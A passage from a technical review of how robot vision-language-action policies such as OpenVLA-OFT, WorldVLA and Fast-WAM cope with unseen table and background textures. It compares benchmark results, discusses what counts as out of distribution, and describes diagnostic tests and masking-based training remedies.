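| WorldVLA | Tokens | 79.1 | 14.5 | 64.6 |

Wrist cameras may not explain why some policies drop more than others, even though the three with the largest drops all rely on a single fixed camera. A wrist camera has a close view of the object and captures less of the room, but OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.4% on new backgrounds with one and 92.5% without. The wrist camera did help with other changes, raising success from 16.8% to 59.7% when the main camera moved and from 68.2% to 85.8% under new lighting.

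A second comparison confirms that a policy can handle a new texture with only one fixed camera. *ENERVERSE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy built on a video generator with OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Object suite, using a single fixed camera for both. With a new floor texture, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 88.4% to 64.9%, while EnerVerse's went from 93.2% to 93.1%. The paper does not report how many floor textures were tested, so these figures may reflect only a few surfaces.

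Pretraining cannot explain the largest contrast in the table either. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA, so both have the same pretraining on images, text and more than 970,000 robot trajectories. Yet with the same single camera view, one lost 51 points and the other lost 3. Pretraining may still matter elsewhere. π0.5 had more varied pretraining than π0 and scores 88.9% on the final background set, compared with 81.4%, but the two models also differ in other ways.

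**The form of the actions** fits the table better than either. The five policies with continuous actions lost between 3 and 16 points, while the five that produce tokens lost between 15 and 65. This may be because OpenVLA and WorldVLA divide each part of a movement into 256 steps and choose one, so a slight change in the image can lead them to choose a quite different step. A policy with continuous output might shift its movement only slightly. Nobody has tested this directly, and four of the five continuous policies belong to the OpenVLA-OFT family, so something else in that family's training could explain the pattern. Continuous actions also don't guarantee robustness, since the policy of Ding and colleagues generates its actions from random noise instead of tokens and still collapsed.

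Variety in the training scenes can remove the gap for a given policy, as RoboTwin's full-data results showed, but it cannot explain why policies with the same robot data differ so much. The modest extra variety within LIBERO did not help. The OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites together did worse on new backgrounds than the models trained on one suite each, by 9 points in the earlier analysis and 2 on the final set. But the suites contain only a few scenes, so this is weak evidence of what training on a thousand textures would do.

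The effect of a new texture clearly depends on which surface it covers. In the EnerVerse test, OpenVLA lost 23.5 points with a new floor but only 6.4 with a new texture on the container. On the ten COLOSSEUM tasks in which the target object could take a new texture, PerAct's success rate was 38.0% with nothing changed, 38.8% with new walls, 28.8% with a new texture on the object and 21.2% with a new texture on the table. When the task was to scoop up a cube with a spatula, PerAct succeeded in 76% of episodes with nothing changed, 72% with new walls, 24% with a new texture on the spatula and 8% with a new texture on the table.

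These results fit the idea that the share of the image that changes matters, since a floor or table covers far more of it than a container or spatula. The walls seem to contradict this, but PerAct's input covers only a cube of space one metre across, which probably excludes most of the wall. Position could also explain the results, because a table's pattern lies directly behind the objects and can obscure their outlines. Separating the two explanations would require changing patches of different sizes on the same table, both near the object and far from it.

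Scores also vary with the choice of test textures and tasks. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA scored 64.9% with the new floor in the EnerVerse test but 45.2% on the 248 background variants in LIBERO-Plus. Both tests used the same ten tasks, and the difference of nearly 20 points is too large to be explained by chance in the episodes. LIBERO-Plus has a wider range of surfaces, and it removed easy variants, which may also have lowered the score.

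The same policy can be robust on one suite and fragile on another. π0-FAST, the version of π0 that produces tokens, scored 97.7% and 95.2% on new backgrounds in the Spatial and Object suites, about the same as its usual 96.4% and 96.8%. On the Goal suite it scored 60.9%, down from its usual 88.6%. Reporting that new textures lowered this policy's score by 18 points would not describe any of these suites well.

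### Changes in combination

A robot in a new building usually faces a new table, new lighting and a slightly different camera angle at once. If a change in texture were minor, adding it to another change should make little difference.

Two studies seem to disagree about how the effects of different changes combine. Xie and colleagues tested 21 pairs of factors in Factor World and found that for 16 of them, success with both changes was within 6% of success with the harder change alone. Fei and colleagues ran each of 15 pairs 2,000 times with OpenVLA-OFT and found that success with both changes was lower than it would be if the two acted independently.

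The studies used different baselines. Let p₀ be the success rate with nothing changed, and p_A and p_B the rates with each change alone.

harder factor alone: the smaller of p_A and p_B

independence: p_A × p_B / p₀

The independence baseline assumes that each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. If both changes lower the success rate, this baseline is always below the success rate under the harder change alone. Suppose p₀ is 100%, p_A is 95% and p_B is 60%. The harder change alone then gives 60%, and the independence baseline is 57%. A measured result of 56.6% would be within 6% of the harder factor, so Xie and colleagues would count it as a pair whose effects hardly compound. It would also be slightly worse than independence, so Fei and colleagues would count it as a harmful interaction. The two headline findings could therefore describe the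 same data.

The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rates when a new background was combined with each other change, taking p₀ as 97.1%. With the new background alone, the success rate was 85.8%, so in each pair the other change is the harder factor.

| Other change | Other change alone | Predicted by independence | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Object layout | 71.8 | 63.4 | 57.0 |
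| Image noise | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Camera position | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Starting pose | 39.1 | 34.5 | 30.0 |

Every measured rate is below both baselines. Even the mildest combination, a new background with new lighting, gave 18% fewer successes than new lighting alone, and none of the 15 pairs would have met the 6% criterion from Factor World. Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of the pairs, and the evidence was strongest for background and camera position.

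The studies' results may differ because Factor World's policies were trained in a range of environments, while OpenVLA-OFT was trained only on LIBERO's standard scenes. A policy that has learned to ignore the table should perform no worse when the table and something else change together than when only the other thing changes.

These results weaken the case that texture is a minor change for a policy trained on a single visual appearance. A new background alone removed 12% of OpenVLA-OFT's successes. When the camera had also moved, a new background removed 34% of the successes that remained after the move. The policy may use familiar features of the table to locate objects, and so locate them less accurately when both the view and the table change.

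When COLOSSEUM applied all its changes at once, success fell by at least 75% for the policies trained on its tasks. PerAct fell from 34.5% to 6.4%, but reached 27.5% when Pumacay and colleagues trained it on scenes with all the changes. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, though the remaining gap of about 7 points suggests that the altered scenes are also inherently somewhat harder.

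### What an average drop conceals

A policy like OpenVLA-OFT does have bigger problems than new tabletops. The main objection to this view is that nobody can tell in advance which policies are like OpenVLA-OFT. In LIBERO-Plus, the average drop for backgrounds is 23 points, but some policies drop less than 5 points and one drops 65. Two policies that start from the same pretrained model are near opposite ends of that range. A developer who skipped the texture test because the average was modest could release a policy that fails on almost every new table.

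The priority of a test also depends on how often the robot will meet each change. A rough estimate of the cost is

expected loss = how often the change occurs × the drop it causes

In a hypothetical example, a company installs OpenVLA-OFT in homes that all have a table unlike the one in training, and the camera gets knocked out of place on 5% of days. Based on the drops in LIBERO-Plus, the new tables would lower average success by 4.7 percentage points and the displaced camera would lower it by 1.9 (5% of 37.4), even though the camera causes a much larger drop when it moves. With WorldVLA, the tables alone would lower success by 65 points.

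Overall scores on benchmarks with many factors can also hide such a failure. Background texture variants make up 11% of LIBERO-Plus, so a policy that failed all of them and passed all the others would still score 89%, higher than any 2026 policy whose total appears above.

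## Whether an unseen texture is out of distribution

An "unseen" tabletop texture may be out of distribution, or it may be a new example from the range of textures the policy has already learned, depending on how the benchmark chose its textures. Designers who want test scenes to look unlike training scenes treat it as out of distribution, while those who rely on visual variety in training treat it as within the learned range.

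### Contexts

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare benchmarks with a framework called the contextual Markov decision process. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in the test scenes. The framework splits the state of a simulation into two parts. The underlying state s, such as the positions of the arm and the bowl, changes from moment to moment. The context c stays fixed for a whole episode, and the simulator draws a new one for the next. For a robot arm, c could include the table's texture, the lamps and the camera position. The policy receives the observation

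o = φ(s, c)

where φ is the renderer. A context can also change the physics, the reward or the starting positions, but a texture changes only φ. The flickering overlays that Liu, Gao and colleagues laid over the camera image would not count as a context, because they changed at every step.

A benchmark then needs a distribution p(c) over contexts, a training set C_train and a test set C_test. The framework does not specify how the two sets relate. Procgen, a collection of video games, trains agents on 200 randomly drawn levels and tests them on the full range, which includes those 200. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a narrower definition, in which the two sets share no contexts but both come from the same p(c), so every test context is unseen but still in distribution.

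Splitting a texture pool at random also draws the training and test textures from the same distribution. Suppose someone shuffles 162 images and puts the first 81 in training. Each test image had an even chance of becoming a training image, so it can hardly be one that the training distribution would almost never produce. The training distribution has to include more than the 81 chosen images. Otherwise, even a training image with one pixel altered would be out of distribution, and the term would be useless.

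### Interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues also sort tests by where the test values lie relative to the training values. In their example, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 in some training scenes while gravity stays at 1, and in the others gravity varies while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is what they call combinatorial interpolation, because training included each value but never the two together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation.

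A plain colour is three numbers, so colours can be placed within a range. Factor World draws its training and test colours from the same range, so testing on a new colour is interpolation. Image files have no such order, and nothing obvious lies between marble and carpet. For unordered factors, Kirk and colleagues count only the values that occurred in training as inside the range. By that rule, every held-out image is an extrapolation along an unordered factor, which they rank as the hardest case.

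So a randomly held-out image is an ordinary draw by the first criterion and the hardest kind of extrapolation by the second. Experiments suggest that the first is the better guide. In Factor World, the largest gap for any factor fell below 0.1 after training in 100 environments, which would be surprising if each new image were as foreign as the second criterion implies. The likely reason is that the second criterion treats each file as an unrelated symbol, even though two photographs of oak have much more in common than a photograph of oak and one of marble.

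New combinations can break a policy without any new texture. In the earlier cup example, reversing the familiar pairing of tables and cup positions made the policy that steered by the table fail every time. A benchmark that checked only whether its test textures were new would miss this failure.

The table places the main designs on this scale.

| Design | Test textures | What else is new in the test |
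|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, random backgrounds | Same pool as training, with possible repeats | Nothing by design |
| RoboTwin, full data | Same library, separate folders | Nothing by design |
| Factor World, divided pool | Same pool, no repeats | Nothing, when only texture changes |
| iGibson | New images from familiar categories of material | Buildings |
| CALVIN, environment D | One new desk | Positions of the drawer, door, button and switch |
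| LIBERO-Plus, background category | Many, after training in a few standard scenes | Nothing by design |
| RoboTwin, clean-to-random | Many, after training with one | Clutter, lighting and table height |

Whether a texture is out of distribution depends on the policy's training data. When a policy trains with a single table, every other table is out of distribution, however ordinary it looks. The same oak tabletop could be far outside the training distribution for a policy trained on RoboTwin's clean data but well inside it for one trained on the full data.

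Kirk and colleagues regard training in one context and testing in many as a strong test of generalisation. They note that such benchmarks concentrate on visual changes because the test is so difficult. At the opposite extreme, training on nearly the whole range and holding out a few random contexts tests little beyond whether the policy has memorised its training scenes. They still recommend this as the standard for all reinforcement learning, since the older practice was to test in the training environment itself. They also warn against using a single test context, as CALVIN does, because a method can become fitted to that one scene.

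### Near-duplicates

A random split is an even weaker test when the pool contains groups of similar images. RoboTwin's library averages 11 images for each of its 1,000 descriptions. It is unclear whether the "seen" and "unseen" folders keep images from the same description together, so the following calculation is hypothetical.

Suppose someone holds out a tenth of the images at random. If a held-out image comes from a description with 11 images, the chance that none of the other ten is in training is about 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Holding out half the library would raise that chance only to about one in a thousand.

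The human filtering probably left some descriptions with fewer images than others, but this makes little difference. At most 473 descriptions could have ended up with a single image, because reaching the total of 11,000 would take nearly all of the original 20 images from each of the other 527. Even then, about 96% of the held-out images would have another image from the same description in training.

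A policy could do well on such a test by learning to ignore about a thousand particular surfaces. Holding out 100 whole descriptions, and all of their roughly 1,100 images, would avoid this. Some overlap could remain because a list compiled from the web and a language model might include both "pale oak planks" and "light wooden boards".

Holding out whole descriptions also gives a more accurate idea of the sample size. If images from one description affect the policy in much the same way, an evaluator learns little more about textures in general from 1,100 test images than from 100.

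Training on images generated from the same description as a test image helps more when the images are alike, but a text-to-image model can produce quite different pictures from one description. An evaluator could measure the effect by training the same policy twice, once with the textures split by image and once with them split by description. If the policy scores 85% on new images of known descriptions and 84% on new descriptions, the shared descriptions hardly helped. If the second score is 60%, splitting by image made the test much too easy.

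### What the policy's pretrained parts have seen

"Unseen" nearly always means absent from the robot data. The image-processing part of a VLA has usually trained on a vast number of internet pictures, which must include a lot of wood, tile and cloth. RoboTwin's textures come from a generator that also learned from internet images, so they probably resemble pictures in many of these models' training data. A held-out tabletop can therefore be absent from the data that taught the policy its movements even though the image-processing part has trained on similar textures.

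The original RoboTwin tests are consistent with the idea that this exposure helps. Chen and colleagues trained all the policies on clean demonstrations and compared them in clean and randomised scenes.

| Policy | Pretrained? | Clean (%) | Randomised (%) | Share of success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Yes | 34.5 | 13.7 | 40 |
| π0 | Yes | 46.4 | 16.3 | 35 |
| ACT | No | 29.7 | 1.7 | 6 |
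| Diffusion Policy | No | 28.0 | 0.6 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplied useful prior knowledge. But RDT and π0 had also trained on large amounts of robot data, and the randomised scenes varied in more than texture, so readers cannot tell from the table how much the earlier images contributed. Exposure is clearly not sufficient, since OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share the same pretraining but lost 51 and 3 points respectively on new backgrounds.

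Xue and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2026 study of fisheye cameras. On a physical robot, their policy used CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions. With a fisheye camera, it scored above 95% on unseen backgrounds after training with only eight. In simulation, their policy used a smaller image network trained from scratch, and its success rose more slowly as they added textures, up to 32. They suggest the pretrained network and the plainer simulated backgrounds as possible reasons, though the tasks also differed. They tested both networks in both settings, but the simulated tests appear to have used familiar scenery, so the comparison does not show why the results on unseen backgrounds differed.

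Whether this exposure is a problem depends on the claim. A company that wants a robot to work in unfamiliar kitchens has no reason to mind if the policy recognises marble from internet pictures. But a researcher who credits the robustness to a new training method has to rule out the pretrained model as the source, for example by comparing results with and without the method on the same pretrained model.

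### Measuring the distance

Designers can measure how far the test textures are from the training textures instead of assuming it. Xue and colleagues passed their candidate scenes through CLIP, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method. Their stated rule was to test on one scene from each group and train on the rest.

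Holding out textures from every group spreads the test scenes over the whole range of appearances, so the score doesn't depend on one type of pattern. It also means that the training set usually includes textures similar to the one in a test scene, which makes the test closer to interpolation than extrapolation. Holding out an entire group would test a new type of pattern. In simulation, the paper reports eight groups but only five test textures, so the team cannot have followed the rule exactly there.

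Embeddings can also give each test texture t a distance from the training set:

d(t) = smallest value of 1 − cos( e(t), e(r) ) over all training textures r

Here e is the embedding and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To interpret d, an evaluator would also calculate it for each training texture, leaving that texture out of the comparison set. If most training textures have a nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.10 to 0.20, a test texture at 0.01 is probably a near-duplicate, one at 0.15 is typical of the training set, and one at 0.50 is a good candidate for being out of distribution. Plotting success rate against d would show whether the policy gets worse gradually or fails only beyond a certain distance.

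The result depends on the model that supplies the embeddings. CLIP may put pale oak close to dark oak because both are wood, while a policy sensitive to brightness reacts to them very differently. The policies in Xue and colleagues' main simulated experiments did not use CLIP. But their policy for the physical robot started from CLIP, so any difference that CLIP fails to encode could be missing from both the distance and the policy's representation of the scene.

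As a simpler measure, the same study counted the distinctive points, such as corners, that a standard detector called ORB finds in each camera frame. A textureless real scene had about 1,300, a wooden desk 2,100 and a highly textured scene 3,600, compared with about 270 in the simulated scenes. A designer could use this count to rank textures, then train on plain surfaces and test on busier ones. But the count measures only how rich a pattern is, so two patterns with the same count can look nothing alike.

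### Unfamiliar or just harder to see

A texture far from those used in training may lower success for a reason unrelated to its novelty. A green block on a green cloth is hard to find even for a policy that has trained on green cloths. Kirk and colleagues point out more generally that when training and test scenes come from different distributions, the test scenes may be inherently easier or harder, and the gap between training and test performance then reflects that difference in difficulty as well as generalisation.

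*ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) separated the two effects. The benchmark tests models that learn without labels to divide a picture into its objects. The models trained on 40,000 simulated scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects and surfaces drawn from 60 materials, such as brick, fabric and forest floor. One extra test set used 25 new materials and four new shapes, including a teapot. Another, CAMO, camouflaged the objects by giving them and the background the same material, so that only shadows, lighting and perspective revealed them.

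The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area. The table lists the six models that did best on ordinary test scenes.

| Model | Ordinary test scenes | New materials and shapes | Camouflaged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 42.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| DTI | 33.8 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| eMORL (updated) | 30.2 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| IODINE | 29.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 |
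| Slot Attention | 22.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 |
| MONet | 19.8 | 19.3 | 10.5 |

Camouflage lowered every model's score more than new materials and shapes did. GNM's score fell 25 points with camouflage and only 1 point with the new materials and shapes.

The models also reconstruct each image, and their reconstruction error shows a different pattern. GNM's error rose from 383 on ordinary scenes to 626 with new materials and shapes, but fell to 353 with camouflage. The error of every other model in the benchmark rose and fell in the same way. New surfaces were therefore harder to reproduce but hardly more difficult to separate into objects. Karazija and colleagues found that GNM reconstructed unfamiliar objects using materials and shapes memorised from training, and that these reconstructions were still good enough to mark roughly where the objects were.

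Redrawing error might therefore be another measure of distance. WAMs that predict video already have a comparable error, which is the difference between their predicted frames and the real ones. However, a low error can also mean that a scene is simple.

These models date from 2021 or earlier, controlled no robots and did poorly even on ordinary scenes, so their scores don't show how current policies would perform. They had also trained on 60 other materials before being tested on new ones, where their scores fell only slightly. By contrast, WorldVLA trained on LIBERO's few standard scenes and lost 65 points on new backgrounds in 2025.

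The distinction itself carries over to robots. To apply it, an evaluator can train a second policy with the test textures included and call its success rate in the test scenes P*. The gap then splits into two parts:

P_T − P_F = (P_T − P*) + (P* − P_F)

The first part estimates how much harder the test scenes are in themselves, and the second how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity. PerAct lost 28 points when COLOSSEUM applied all its changes at once. By this calculation, 7 of those points were due to difficulty and 21 to unfamiliarity. In RoboTwin, policies trained on the full data do as well in randomised scenes as in clean ones, so the difficulty part is close to zero.

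### A graded test

A benchmark could replace its single "unseen" score with four.

| Test | How to build it | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New image of a known material | Hold out single images at random | The policy memorised particular images |
| New material | Hold out whole descriptions, such as every image of cork | Training covered too few materials |
| New type of pattern | Hold out a whole cluster, such as everything striped | The policy ignores the kinds of surface it knows, but not surfaces in general |
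| Object hidden by its background | Give the table a training texture that matches the object | The policy has trouble finding the object, even on a familiar surface |

The camouflage test uses a familiar texture, as CAMO does, so that a new texture cannot cause a failure. It changes the table to match the object because recolouring the object could make an instruction such as "pick up the red block" wrong. Training a policy on camouflaged scenes would show how much success is possible in those scenes.

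If each test used 100 textures with one episode on each, two scores near 50% on a single task would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the scores were averaged over ten tasks, with different textures for each, a difference of between 4 and 5 points would be enough.

Suppose two policies both succeed in 90% of episodes under training conditions. One scores 89%, 84%, 52% and 40% on the four tests, in the order of the table, and the other scores 70%, 68%, 66% and 60%, so both average 66%. The first would probably work on a new wooden table but not on a striped cloth, and its developers should add new types of pattern to its training. The second drops 20 points on new images of familiar materials, so its developers should start by adding more images of the materials they already have.

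## What a policy that passes the test relies on

Suppose a policy trained with a wooden table puts a bowl in a drawer just as often when the table is covered in blue tiles. It may have learned to find the bowl by its shape, so the table makes no difference. But it may depend mainly on a camera whose view hardly changed, such as one on the wrist that points at the bowl. Or it may repeat a movement memorised from the demonstrations, which works as long as the bowl is near its usual place. A policy of any of these kinds would pass a texture test, although the last kind has not learned to find bowls.

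Other changes to the scene can tell these policies apart.

| What the policy relies on | New table texture | Outside camera blacked out | Bowl moved well away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl's shape in the outside camera's image | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| The wrist camera's view | Succeeds | Often succeeds | Succeeds if the bowl comes into view |
| A memorised movement | Succeeds | Depends on which image triggers the movement | Fails |

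### Blacked-out cameras and moved objects

Fei and colleagues found that several policies succeeded almost as often when backgrounds or lighting changed. To find out why, they first replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was black. When only the outside camera's image was black and the wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes, although a black outside image was itself unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues concluded that lighting changes do these models little harm because such changes mostly affect the outside view.

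The all-black result shows that the policies need an image, but not how they use it. A policy that used the image only to recognise its task, and then repeated the movement it had memorised for that task, would also fail on black frames.

A wrist camera explains robustness to texture less well than robustness to lighting. OpenVLA-OFT did equally well on new backgrounds with and without one. The world-action model that Ding and colleagues tested had two wrist cameras, and its performance still collapsed when the table and walls changed. A wrist camera that points down at an object also films the table around it, so a new table texture still appears in the image.

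Fei and colleagues then split their layout changes into two kinds. Adding distracting objects hardly lowered the success of π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target object lowered it sharply. They took the first result as a sign that the models focus on the target, and the second as a sign that they had learned mainly where the target usually is. Memorised movements could explain both results. If the gripper always heads for the usual place, an extra tin on the table makes no difference unless it is in the way.

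With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the original one, and its success fell substantially only on the Long suite. In another test, Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Each training scene in the Object suite has only one task, so a policy can match the demonstrations without using the instruction.

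### Memorised movements in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence of memorisation. It took tasks that models had learned and replaced the target object, moved it, removed it or garbled the instruction. The arm's path stayed nearly the same each time. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm picked up a tin of alphabet soup when that stood in the bottle's place, closed its gripper on empty air when nothing stood there, and still fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters.

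Beyond these individual examples, Zhou and colleagues measured how success depends on the target object's position. OpenVLA and π0 had no successes once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place (20 cm if the unit is a metre, as elsewhere in LIBERO). π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues found that even when an object was moved only slightly, the gripper went towards the object's old position. If the policy had failed for the simpler reason that no demonstration included a reach to the new spot, the gripper would have headed for the object and missed.

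A policy can score well on altered objects because it has memorised where to move. LIBERO-PRO also varies the colour, texture and size of objects, and the models often do well in that test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mostly to overfitting. A policy that sends the gripper to a fixed place is hardly affected by the colour of the object there.

Repeating movements can't be the whole explanation, however. A policy that only replayed a movement would do just as well with new backgrounds, yet OpenVLA lost 51 points with them in LIBERO-Plus. The policy may use the image to choose which movement to repeat, and choose wrongly when the background is unfamiliar.

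In *More Than Picturing the Future*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in LaST₀, a VLA that predicts features of future camera frames before it acts. They recorded the model's internal features for the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, both in the original scenes and with new backgrounds, using 20 starting states per task. They then matched each new-background recording to the task whose average features in the original scenes were closest. For the five tasks whose scenes visibly changed, the match was correct only 2% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the new backgrounds were misleading. Most recordings matched one of three living-room tasks, which suggests that the features mainly reflected the room.

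Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict features of both the whole frame and the region around the object and its destination. Its features matched the correct task 66% of the time. Better recognition did not guarantee much better performance. On the Spatial suite in LIBERO-PRO's new environments, the model succeeded in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 29.8% for LaST₀. The difference was larger on a physical robot with coloured paper over the workspace, where the success rates were 37.5% and 6.7%.

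### Covering parts of the training images

Developers can make a policy less dependent on the background without building new scenes, as Ding and colleagues did in a study published in December 2026. Their main model was Fast-WAM. The version with standard training on RoboTwin's fixed background is the policy whose performance collapsed in their background test described earlier.

The remedy was to cover parts of the camera images during training. Half of the training samples stayed intact. For each of the others, the software drew a random share between 0 and 100% and covered about that much of the image:

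o′ = m × o + (1 − m) × c

Here o is the original image, m is 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each covered one, and c is the colour or pattern that replaces the covered pixels. The model still had to produce the recorded actions and predict the uncovered future frames. No pixels were covered at test time.

The shape of the covering mattered a great deal. The simplest version used one plain rectangle, while the best versions used varied shapes, half of them outlines of objects cut from photographs and half computer-generated patterns. None of these shapes came from robot scenes. In the table, D is the measure described earlier of how much the policy's actions change when only the background changes.

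| Covering used in training | Success, training background (%) | Success, unseen backgrounds (%) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.247 |
| One rectangle, one camera | 78.4 | 27.4 | 0.138 |
| Scattered pixels in one colour, one camera | 82.7 | 34.8 | 0.125 |
| Varied shapes, plain cutouts, one camera | 80.6 | 50.6 | 0.083 |
| Varied shapes, textured cutouts, one camera | 79.2 | 53.4 | 0.080 |
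| Textured version, spread thinly over three cameras | 80.9 | 41.2 | 0.104 |
| Textured version, full strength on three cameras | 80.2 | 58.1 | 0.056 |

When the background changed, the best version's actions varied less than a quarter as much as the standard policy's, and it succeeded more than seven times as often on unseen backgrounds. Success on the training background poorly predicted success on unseen ones. Scattered pixels gave the highest success on the training background, but much lower success than varied shapes on unseen backgrounds.

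Covering works partly by adding visual variety, since a coloured shape over the table acts like a new patch of table. Two results support this. Covering helped less on RoboCasa, where the demonstrations already had random backgrounds. The best version raised success there by 19 points, from 53.9% to 73.3%, compared with 50 points on RoboTwin. Textured cutouts also did little better than plain ones. Similarly, plain colours alone brought most of the benefit in earlier work on domain randomisation.

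Varied shapes did much better than scattered pixels, and variety of colour cannot explain the difference. A plausible reason is that scattered pixels leave a coarse picture of the whole table, while a large shape can hide a large part of it and force the policy to act without seeing that part. Ding and colleagues did not test the size, connectedness and arrangement of the shapes separately, so they cannot say which of these matters.

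The benefit did not depend on how Fast-WAM learns. The team also trained one version to generate video and actions jointly and another to infer the actions from the video. Covering one camera's images with varied shapes raised success on unseen backgrounds from 11.0% to 65.0% for the first version and from 16.4% to 63.8% for the second.

The team then trained two policies for a two-armed physical robot, one with the full-strength covering and one without. They tested each policy on five tasks in five conditions, with 30 trials per combination, or 1,500 trials in all. The table shows success rates in per cent.

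| Condition | Standard training | With covering |
|---|---|---|
| Training appearance | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7 | 78.0 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3 | 65.3 |
| Low light | 10.0 | 72.7 |
| Distracting objects | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| Average of the four changes | 15.3 | 68.0 |

Covering greatly improved the robot's success on the new tabletops. For example, it lifted a black bag from the blue tabletop in 28 of 30 trials, compared with none before. But the gain with distracting objects was small enough to be chance, and in one task success fell from 20 trials to 17. Learning not to depend on the tabletop evidently did little to help the policy tell its target from other objects, so a good score on new textures would be a poor predictor of its performance on a cluttered table.

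### Shape, texture and internal features

Another approach is to look for the cues that vision networks use. The best-known result predates VLAs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of image classifier, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. They used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

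The networks had little need to learn shape, because texture was often enough for the training task. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the right answer in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photos. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every training photo with the style of a random painting, ResNet-50's preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks depend mainly on texture. They point out that the misleading texture in the mixed pictures covered the background as well as the object. The human volunteers had also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away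 fine texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes by shuffling small squares of the image. ConvNeXtV2, a more modern network, kept 65% after the shuffling.

The two findings are compatible, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still perform well without texture. The conflict test is also less relevant than the test without texture to a robot on a new table, since usually only the table changes and the bowl keeps its own surface.

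Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested directly whether a preference for shape helps robots. They froze 15 pretrained vision models and trained small policies on their output for ten simulated tasks. They then changed the textures and lighting and added distracting objects. Preference for shape predicted success under these changes for CNNs but not for vision transformers, newer networks that divide an image into patches and compute how much weight, or attention, to give each one.

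For vision transformers, a better predictor was how closely the area of high attention matched the outlines of objects, even though nobody had trained the models to find outlines. Models pretrained for robot manipulation had no advantage, and the best of them ranked seventh. Burns and colleagues also compared two vision transformers on a physical robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under new lighting and in new positions. The one whose attention matched outlines more closely succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, and the other in none. This result is suggestive, but the test was very small.

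These policies used frozen vision models, whereas most VLAs continue to train theirs on robot data. *Don't Blind Your VLA* examined what this training does to OpenVLA. When asked about an object, an ordinary vision-language model concentrated its attention on that object, while OpenVLA's attention spread over the background and other objects. OpenVLA's internal features for cups, bottles and knives also overlapped, whereas those of Prismatic, the model it was built from, formed separate groups. Attention maps show where a model attends but not whether its actions depend on that area, so they are weaker evidence than a test that changes the scene.

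The team also measured which visual knowledge OpenVLA retained. OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm that had to put a carrot on whichever board showed a named colour, shape or symbol, while Prismatic answered questions about still images of the same scenes. Both models scored 69% on colours, but Prismatic scored 59% to OpenVLA's 40% on shapes, and 62% to 24% on public information signs. The arm's movements were equally easy in every version, so difficulty with movement cannot explain why OpenVLA matched Prismatic only on colour. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA retained its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for controlling a robot and common in robot data.

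Further training on a new robot task degraded OpenVLA's visual features a little more. A simple classifier using these features identified 79.9% of ImageNet photos before this training and 77.5% afterwards. With the method that keeps the features close to those of a frozen vision model, it identified 82.1%. As described earlier, this method also raised success on unseen textures, so general visual features and robustness to texture improved together in this experiment.

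### When ignoring texture is a fault

The carrot task also shows that a policy should not ignore every texture. A texture is irrelevant only if the correct action would be the same without it. The symbols in this task are textures on otherwise identical boards, so a policy that ignored them could only guess. A kitchen robot likewise needs texture when someone asks for the striped mug or the wooden spoon.

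Texture can also indicate how to handle an object. A glass tumbler and a steel one may have the same shape, but the glass one needs a gentler grip. Since a simulator's textures do not affect the physics, training on random object textures teaches a policy that an object's texture indicates nothing about how to handle it. That is correct in the simulator but often wrong outside it. Randomising only the table and walls avoids most of this problem.

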